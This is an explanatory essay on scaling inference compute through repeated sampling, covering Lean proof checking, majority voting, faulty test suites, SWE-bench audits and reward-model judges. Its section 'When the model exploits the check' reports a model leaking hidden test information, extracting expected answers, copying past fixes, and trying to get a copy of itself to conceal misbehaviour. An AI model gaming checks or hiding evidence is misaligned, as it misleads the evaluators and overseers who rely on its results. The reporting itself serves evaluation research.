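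When a model can make thousands of attempts, the check has to rule out tricks. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, to confirm that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy and that the model hasn't redefined any of the theorem's terms. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so a model can't assume the result as an axiom. It then runs the entire proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each logical step. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false positives to be extremely rare and easy enough to recognise.

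People still have to check that the formal statement captures the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a proof-search agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of them asked about the "density" of a set of numbers, which mathematicians can define in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The proofs were valid, but mathematicians had to decide which one answered Erdős's question.

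Lean reduces the compute needed to check a proof, partly by making the proof harder to write. In 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known Erdős problem about points separated by equal distances. According to Epoch AI, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the written proof could cite but that was missing from Lean's library. In the cost formula, Lean reduces v to almost nothing but raises g. It also lowers p, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to formalise it.

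Formalising and verifying an answer can take much less time than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

### What repeated attempts at the Erdős problems found

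Researchers can use FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open conjectures, to estimate p for research mathematics. Company announcements rarely make this possible. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for example, presented ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that such demonstrations usually leave out the failed attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

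In the official test, each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Each attempt was itself a kind of search, since the model could run Lean on its partial work, use mathematical software and consult an offline library of papers. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, one resolution costs about $10,000.

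They also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. In all, it resolved five of the 68.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

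All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. That is over four times the cost in the official test, because the extra money mostly went to conjectures Astra never resolved.

The success rates vary widely, as Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would suggest. Astra resolved two conjectures every time, resolved three some of the time, and failed every attempt on most of the rest. Two to five failures on a single conjecture are weak evidence, but Astra failed 172 times in a row across these conjectures. If it had a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of no successes would be only about 3%. Its average chance on these conjectures was therefore probably below 2% per attempt. At several hundred dollars per attempt, a success would probably cost more than $10,000.

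Repeated attempts would have been worthwhile on conjectures 548 and 571, where a developer who stopped after one failure could easily have missed a proof. But nobody knew in advance which conjectures were like those two, so one sensible policy would be to make a few attempts at each conjecture and then wait for a better model.

Better models arrived soon afterwards. By late October, 17 conjectures had been solved, including Astra's five. Epoch AI credits many of the 17 to a single release of proofs by OpenAI, from a model the public can't yet use. OpenAI may have used more compute per problem, so the comparison with Astra isn't exact.

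### OpenAI's manuscripts, with and without Lean

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which the model produced after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because a group can cover several results and OpenAI published only the ones it judged significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports.

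About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A mathematician can check one of these by running the proof through Lean and reading only the formal statement, to confirm that it matches the manuscript's claim. This shows whether the proof is correct, though not whether the result is new or important. For the results without a Lean version, someone has to read the argument, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

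The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the two related ones. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair the proof. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean would reject the step that depends on it. These corrections amount to about 2% of the manuscripts, but they cover only the problems that people noticed and OpenAI acted on within days, so we can't infer the final error rate from them.

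Even specialists can find the manuscripts hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI had met the same difficulty in February with ten research problems from a project called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

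First Proof's second round gives some idea of how much work refereeing takes. Its organisers recruited 30 expert referees to review 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups has one main result, about 216 results lack a Lean version, and reviewing those to the same standard would take roughly 430 to 650 referee reports. The model could produce another batch of manuscripts long before the referees finished.

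## How far does majority voting go without a check?

Majority voting needs no proof checker, trained scorer or referee, so a developer can use it when nobody can check the answers. It usually beats a single attempt, but the gains stop early because extra votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often.

### How self-consistency works

Wang and colleagues called their version of voting self-consistency. It has three steps:

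1. The prompt shows the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that it reasons in the same way.
2. The model answers the question many times, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies.
3. A program extracts the final answer from each sample, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer that appears most often.

In one test question, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model took the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its random samples reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Majority voting counts these as two votes for 25.

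With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's score on school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Majority voting relies on a program that matches final answers exactly, so researchers who use it on free text first have to group answers with the same meaning.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample's vote by the probability the model assigned to it. This scored 74.1%, almost the same as equal votes, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its samples, right or wrong.

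### Where the vote ends up

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the vote will be wrong too, even if many samples contain the right one. Over a set of questions, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right.

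Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove this and show how quickly it happens. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. Let δ be the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up, and let A be the number of possible answers. The chance that n votes return anything other than the most common answer is then at most

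A × e^(−nδ²/2)

Suppose a model gets one question right 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. It gets a second question right 30% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 35% of the time, and spreads the remaining 35% over many rare answers. The table shows the approximate chance that majority voting returns the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Voting, right answer 40%, three errors at 20% | Voting, right answer 30%, popular error 35% | Reliable verifier, right answer 30%, popular error 35% |
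|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 62% | 42% | 97% |
| 40 | 89% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2% | over 99.9% |

Even on the question with the popular error, voting helps at first. After a few samples, the rare answers rarely win, and the vote is close between the right answer and the popular error. The vote is most accurate with about ten samples, because a small vote is noisy enough for the right answer to win fairly often. Beyond that, more samples make the popular error more likely to win. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that if a wrong answer has probability q and the right one a smaller probability p, the chance of a correct vote with n samples is at most e^(−n(√q − √p)²). For this question, that bound is below 0.01% with 5,000 samples.

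The developer can't tell from the votes whether the most common answer is right. With 1,000 samples, the most common answer might get about 40% of the votes on one question and about 35% on another, and nothing in the counts would show that the second answer is wrong.

The number of samples needed to settle a vote depends mostly on the gap between the two leading answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, estimates that identifying the leader with 95% confidence takes at most about 4/g² samples, where g is the gap as a fraction. That is about 100 samples for a gap of 20 percentage points and 1,600 for a gap of 5.

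### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that a majority can be more reliable than its members goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

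Majority voting over samples from one model can fall well short of what Condorcet's theorem predicts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn from Llama 3. The version with 8 billion parameters got school arithmetic questions right in 77% of its samples. At that rate, the theorem would predict a nearly perfect majority vote with thousands of samples, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%.

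The 77% is an average over easy and hard questions. If one sample gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the other samples are more likely to be wrong as well. Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation at 0.47, where 0 means independence and 1 means that all samples for a question are right or wrong together.

Voters can make the same mistake without influencing each other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Jurors who hear the same misleading witness may all reach the wrong verdict, even if they vote in secret. Samples from one model have even more in common, because they share training data, weights and the wording of the question.

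For any one question, a model's samples are independent, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of a small model and found that its success rate on each question varied between runs by little more than chance would produce. But Condorcet also assumed that each voter is usually right, and on hard questions the model is usually wrong. If we average over all questions, the model is usually right, but its errors are no longer independent. The two assumptions rarely hold together, and philosophers have found the same problem with human voters.

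Condorcet's requirement that each voter be right more than half the time is stricter than necessary when there are many possible answers. The right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one, as in the question where it had 40% of the votes.

### How much training compute voting can replace

Majority voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but not errors that most samples share, such as a misreading caused by a question's wording or a fact the model learned wrongly. The gain therefore depends on how many of the model's errors vary between samples.

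Bay and Yearick tested majority voting on 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 samples per problem from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A single sample was right 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% with about 64 samples and then barely improved, although the samples included a right answer for 88% of the problems. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced a right answer that voting didn't return. More than half the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer got the most votes but not a majority.

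Voting can still make up for a moderate difference in model size. Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Llemma, a mathematics model, on competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 41.0% with 32 votes, while the 34-billion-parameter version scored 33.0% with a single attempt. The smaller model used about 6.6 times as much inference compute.

Majority voting can't make up for a large difference in training compute. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of school arithmetic, the 8-billion-parameter Llama levelled off at 87% as votes were added, while the 70-billion-parameter version was right in 93% of single samples. With a reliable verifier, the smaller model could have reached 100%, because at least one of its 10,000 samples for each problem was right.

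Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 samples give most of the benefit of voting, while Brown and colleagues saw the gains level off only after several hundred. Harder problems usually need more samples because the model spreads its answers more widely and the leading answers are closer together. Bay and Yearick propose stopping at roughly the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. This can be much too early. For the question with a right answer at 40% and three wrong answers at 20% each, the rule gives about four samples, and a vote of four is right only about half the time.

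The votes also give a rough measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on school arithmetic rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer. When agreement is low, a developer could send the question to a person. High agreement is a less reliable signal, because samples that make the same mistake also agree.

### Changing the limit

To raise the limit, a developer has to change which answer is most common or how the votes count. One suggestion is to make the samples more varied, for example by rewording the question. Bay and Yearick predict that this will raise the limit, but they have not yet tested it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues that there is no systematic reason for variety to help voting. Best-of-n improves with any change that makes a right answer more likely to appear at least once, but voting improves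 only if the right answer overtakes every wrong one. More variety could also take votes away from a right answer that was already ahead. If this argument is right, rewording would help mainly when the original wording had caused the popular error.

Another option is to weight each vote by a score from a reward model. Wu and colleagues prove that this weighted vote also has a limit, since it settles on the answer with the largest total of probability multiplied by score. They argue informally that the limit is higher than for plain voting if the reward model is "better than random", meaning it gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

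That condition isn't strong enough for every question. In the question where the right answer has a probability of 30% and the popular wrong answer 35%, suppose their samples score 0.70 and 0.65 on average. The weighted totals are then 0.21 and about 0.23, so the wrong answer still wins. The right answer wins only if its average score is more than about 1.17 times that of the wrong answer, because the wrong answer has about 1.17 times as many votes.

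In Wu and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% with one attempt, 36.1% with a plain vote of 32 samples, and 39.7% with a vote weighted by a reward model. Using the same reward model to guide a search helped more. The search drew more continuations from promising partial solutions, and a plain vote on its results scored 44.1% with about 25% more compute. Because the search changed which answers the model produced, it could move the limit itself.

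### When the right answer is in the minority

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) compares voting with a scorer on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. The scorer is an "inverse" model, trained to take a question and an answer and reconstruct the reasoning that led to the answer. It scores a sample by estimating how probable the sample's reasoning is, given the question and the sample's answer. Korman calls this a verifier, although it works as a reward model.

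A small model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote 32 samples per puzzle, and each method had to pick one. Korman counted only puzzles with at least one right and one wrong sample, because the choice makes no difference on the others. On the counted puzzles, voting picked a wrong sample 24.7% of the time, and the inverse model did so 3.1% of the time.

Almost the whole difference came from puzzles where fewer than half the samples were right.

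| Share of puzzles or questions where each method chose a right sample | Voting | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right samples in the majority (2,096 puzzles) | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, right samples in the minority (1,387 puzzles) | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| School arithmetic, right samples in the majority (331 questions) | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| School arithmetic, right samples in the minority (141 questions) | 19.3% | 38.3% |

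Voting can pick the right answer even when less than half the samples are right, if the wrong answers are scattered. On Countdown, voting was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 19.6% for picking a sample at random. Korman's claim that voting does no better than random choice when right samples are in the minority is true for school arithmetic but not for Countdown.

The inverse model also needed far fewer samples than majority voting. When sampling stopped as soon as a sample scored above a threshold, the model chose correctly on 96.2% of the Countdown puzzles, using about four samples on average. Voting reached only 75.3% with all 32 samples.

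On school arithmetic, the inverse model did about as well as voting overall, gaining about 27 questions where right samples were in the minority and losing about 23 where they were in the majority. Korman notes that a Countdown answer is a whole expression, which reveals much of the reasoning behind it, while an arithmetic answer is a single number. A program can also calculate the expression's value and reject every wrong answer, so the inverse model's large advantage over voting came on the task that already had an easy, reliable check.

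## What happens when the check accepts wrong answers?

The check for Countdown is exact, but most checks that take little compute, including software test suites, sometimes accept a wrong answer. A developer who keeps drawing samples until one passes will therefore get some wrong answers, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

### The false-positive ceiling

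Suppose that on a given problem each sample is right with probability p. The check accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is right and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The first answer to pass is therefore right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Samples are independent, so, on a given problem, an answer that passes on the 500th attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first.

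Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, all 100 right answers pass, along with 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 100 of the 190 answers that pass are right, or about 53%. A developer who allows one sample gets a right answer 10% of the time. Allowing 10 samples raises this to 46% and 20 samples to 52%, but no number of samples can raise it above about 53%.

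A larger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt therefore beats this smaller model, no matter how many samples the smaller one draws. The smaller model would reach 80% only if the check accepted fewer than about 2.8% of wrong answers. If the larger model also used the faulty check, its accuracy would rise to about 98%.

The check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 10 in this example, so odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9. If the model were right once in 10,000 attempts, the same check would leave only about one right answer in every 1,000 that pass. When right answers are rare, most of the answers that pass are right only if f is smaller than p. If a developer needs a million samples to find one right answer, the check must accept fewer than about one wrong answer in a million. The wide range that Villalobos and Atkinson give for unlimited checks, with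 up to six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute, therefore depends on a nearly perfect check.

### Short programs with better and worse tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on short Python programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to two older sets of programming tasks. They treated the original tests as the developer's check and used the larger sets to decide whether a program was correct. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut the decimals off every number passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the added ones.

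The researchers drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then calculated how often programs that passed the original tests were correct. This share was lower for models with lower single-attempt accuracy, and the relationship was nearly linear. For many of the weaker models, the share was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of samples would have let them match GPT-4o with those tests. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

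Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass because the tests have gaps. The formula gives a simpler explanation. The share of passing answers that are right falls as p falls, even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often. Suppose a check accepts all right programs and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, 98% of its passing answers are right. If it is right 20% of the time, only 71% are. The experiment confirms that the ceiling exists, but it doesn't show that a weak model's mistakes are harder to catch.

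### When to stop sampling

A program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, subtracted zero to eight points for a wrong program that passed the check, and gave nothing when no sample passed. They did not subtract points for compute. With a four-point penalty, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to draw no samples. When it was low, some models, including the Code Llama family, gained from many more samples, and the researchers could not explain the difference between models.

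Extra samples can do harm even when they are free and each is as good as the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so a developer who is still sampling is probably working on a hard one, where a larger share of the programs that pass the check are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, using figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table shows what these rates imply for each further sample.

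| Sample | Chance that the task is easy | Right and passes | Wrong and passes | Worth drawing if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 times the value of a right one |
| Second, after one failure | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 times |
| Third, after two failures | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 times |

A developer can learn something about the task as well as the program from a failed test. After two failures, it may be better to pass the task to a stronger model or a person than to keep sampling.

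### Stronger models and real software

The models in that experiment are now old, and researchers have moved from short functions to bugs and features in real software. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of such tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A higher success rate raises the ceiling for any given check, but the tests in these benchmarks also accept some wrong answers.

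Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. The programmers who fixed the bugs wrote the tests to confirm their own fixes, and had no reason to rule out every wrong alternative. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes from AI agents passed without the conversion.

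The researchers strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. They then retested 11,041 fixes from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

These figures also give a rough value for f. Of the leading agent's fixes, 16.6% passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and at most 21.2% were wrong and failed the original tests. So at least 44% of its wrong fixes passed the original tests, if the stronger tests are correct. If every bug were equally hard, retrying until the original tests passed would raise the agent's share of correct fixes from 62% to at most 79%. Because bugs vary in difficulty, the true limit is probably lower.

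Language models wrote the stronger tests and helped decide which fixes were wrong, so some of the rejected fixes may be fine. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), compared fixes that passed the tests with the human versions. Among 77 suspicious fixes it examined by hand, about 47% behaved differently because they implemented a similar idea in another way, and 27% because they changed more behaviour than the human fix did. It also found that some bug reports were too vague, which can allow more than one correct fix.

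### Using a faulty check to screen for a better one

The ceiling applies to a developer who uses any answer that passes the faulty check. A developer who also has a reliable but expensive check, such as an expert's review, can use the faulty check to choose which answers the expert sees.

Suppose the model is right 1% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 are right and 90 of those pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. An expert then reviews the 585 answers that passed and finds the 90 right ones, which is 6.5 reviews for each right answer. Without the check, the expert would need 100 reviews for each. The developer needs 111 samples for each right answer found instead of 100, because the check rejects some right answers.

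The table uses the prices from the earlier cost example, with $100 for an expert review and one cent for the cheap check.

| Expected cost of a success | Expert reads every sample | Cheap check first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model ($1 per sample, right 1% of the time) | $10,100 | $762 |
| Larger model ($20 per sample, right 10% of the time) | $1,200 | $372 |

Screening helps both models, but it helps the smaller one more, which now needs only about twice as much compute per success as the larger one. A faulty check can therefore restore much of the ability to replace training compute with inference compute, as long as a better check follows it. AlphaCode used the example tests in this way.

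This check cuts the number of expert reviews per right answer by at most a factor of t/f, or 18, however rare right answers are. If the model were right once in 10,000 attempts, the expert would still have to read about 560 answers for each right one. When right answers are that rare, the check passes about one sample in 20, so a fixed number of expert hours covers at most about 20 times as many samples as it would without the check.

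### Several checks at once

A developer without a reliable check can require an answer to pass several unreliable ones. If the checks fail independently, their values of t/f multiply. In the example where the model is right 10% of the time and each check accepts 10% of wrong answers, an answer that passes one check is right 53% of the time. This rises to 92% for an answer that passes two checks and 99% for one that passes three.

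Checks are independent here if a wrong answer that passes one is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next. Running the same test suite twice adds nothing, and a second suite adds little if its programmer misread the task in the same way as the first. Suppose 3% of wrong answers contain an error that none of the checks can detect. The checks then accept at least 3% of wrong answers, and the ceiling in this example is 79% no matter how many checks the developer adds.

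The work on SWE-bench Verified suggests that such shared gaps are common. An earlier tool, UTBoost, also used language models to write extra tests, but it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks and lowered the leading agent's score by one point. Yu and colleagues deliberately looked for gaps by writing tests for code that the fix affected but no test had run. They also had a model write wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, then wrote new tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for 251 tasks. The contrast suggests that a second check is much more useful when it is written to cover known gaps in the first.

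Checks that examine different things are less likely to accept the same wrong answer. A test suite shows what a program does on the inputs it includes, while a reviewer can notice a problem on an input that nobody tested. But both depend on the same description of the task, so a mistake in the description can get past both.

### Passing the tests and passing review

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, has compared test results with human review in two studies. Its *Research Update*, from August 2025, covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

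Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, so the study provides little evidence of how often tests are wrong. One of the four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers took on the tasks. An unfinished answer can therefore still save work if someone is available to repair it.

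METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, after adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 fixes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

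METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections may reflect the artificial setting, since the bugs were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. Still, the result means that expert reviewers also make mistakes. If experts rejected about a third of right answers at random, the developer in the screening example would need about 9.6 reviews per success instead of 6.5, and would have to draw about 50% more samples.

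Maintainers also apply a stricter standard than the tests. They rejected some fixes because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else, and others because the style was poor. For a developer who only needs working code, the fixes rejected for style are not false positives. METR points out that each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a fix after review. With better instructions or a round of comments, the models might have written acceptable versions of many rejected fixes, so the results don't show that they were unable to.

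### Tests that reject right answers

Stroebl and colleagues considered it less serious for a check to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one, because the developer can draw another sample. They noted that a check might reject every right answer, but weren't sure that this happens in practice. OpenAI's audits have since found some tasks where the check rejects nearly every right answer.

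OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In the largest group of flawed tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, so it would fail a correct fix that didn't include a function with that name.

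METR found far fewer errors of this kind. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests and found correct ones for only one of 27 tasks. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and overly strict tests would be more common among those tasks.

A test like the get_annotation one rejects most right fixes, but a model that saw the original fix in training may remember the name and pass. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In the formula, t is close to zero for ordinary right answers, so drawing more samples mainly finds answers where the model guessed or remembered the missing detail.

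OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, while a group of software engineers reviewed them separately and found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the audit could have missed flaws that the filter didn't detect. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's review of the whole set, which judged between 15% and 24% of the tasks to be unsolvable or to have tests that were too narrow.

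The engineers in OpenAI's audit named tests that let incomplete work through as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Those figures are much lower than *SWE-ABS* would suggest, since Yu and colleagues could also strengthen the tests for about half the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI was looking for tasks broken badly enough to distort scores, while Yu and colleagues counted any task for which they could write a wrong fix that passed or find untested code. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a developer who plans to draw thousands of samples, because some of them are likely to hit a gap that a single attempt would rarely hit.

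VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports similar findings from Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, which judged about a third of the SWE-bench Pro verdicts it reviewed to be wrong. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, but its own benchmark shows one remedy. Epoch AI describes it as 113 newly written tasks, each with a handmade check of what the program does, not how it is written. Making a quick check more reliable in this way takes more human work per task, which the developer must do before drawing any samples.

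### When the model exploits the check

The value of f depends on the model as well as the check, because a capable model may find ways to pass without solving the task. The formula leaves this out by keeping f fixed for a given check. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

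METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

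The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and any estimate above 270 hours is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. All three estimates used the same check, but counting every answer it accepted as correct gave an estimate more than 20 times as high as the usual method did.

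This contrasts with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that stronger models produce fewer false positives. Those false positives were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, and stronger models make fewer mistakes. Finding a weakness in the test environment takes skill, so a stronger model might do it more often. METR adds that the wording of the instructions probably affects how often models cheat, so developers may be able to reduce cheating by changing the wording.

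Repeated sampling makes even rare cheating matter. Suppose a model solves a hard task on 1% of attempts and cheats its way past the tests on 0.5%. A third of the passing attempts are then cheats, but someone who read a few dozen random attempts would probably see none. Adding a second check doesn't solve the problem if the model can hide its cheating, and METR says that OpenAI reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR's usual method would also count undetected cheats as successes, so even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high.

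## Can a reward model or an AI judge take the place of a check?

Many tasks have neither a proof checker nor a test suite. A developer can still use best-of-n on these tasks by having a reward model or an AI judge score the samples. This beats taking a single answer whenever scores tend to rise with quality. But it is much weaker than using a reliable verifier, and past some number of samples, drawing more can make the chosen answer worse.

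### What a noisy score is worth

Suppose that the quality of a model's answers to a question follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Measure quality in standard deviations above the model's average answer, and let r be the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If scores and quality are jointly normal, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of n samples is

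r × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is 1.54 for 10 samples, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large n it grows roughly in line with √(2 ln n), so each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before. Even a perfect judge needs between 500 and 600 samples to double the gain it gets from ten. A judge with r = 0.5 gains 1.62 standard deviations from 1,000 samples, about what a perfect judge gains from 12.

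A reliable verifier does far better than the judge with r = 0.5 when only the best answers count. Suppose an answer is right if it is in the top 1% of the model's answers. With 1,000 samples, a reliable verifier will almost certainly find a right one, while the judge's highest-scoring answer is right only about 21% of the time.

The table converts these gains into training compute by assuming, for illustration, that ten times as much training compute raises the average answer by one standard deviation.

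| Extra training compute to match | Samples needed with a perfect judge | Samples needed with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 27 |
| 100 times | 27 | about 19,000 |
| 1,000 times | about 440 | about 600 million |

A different assumption about training would change the numbers, but a noisier judge always shortens the span.

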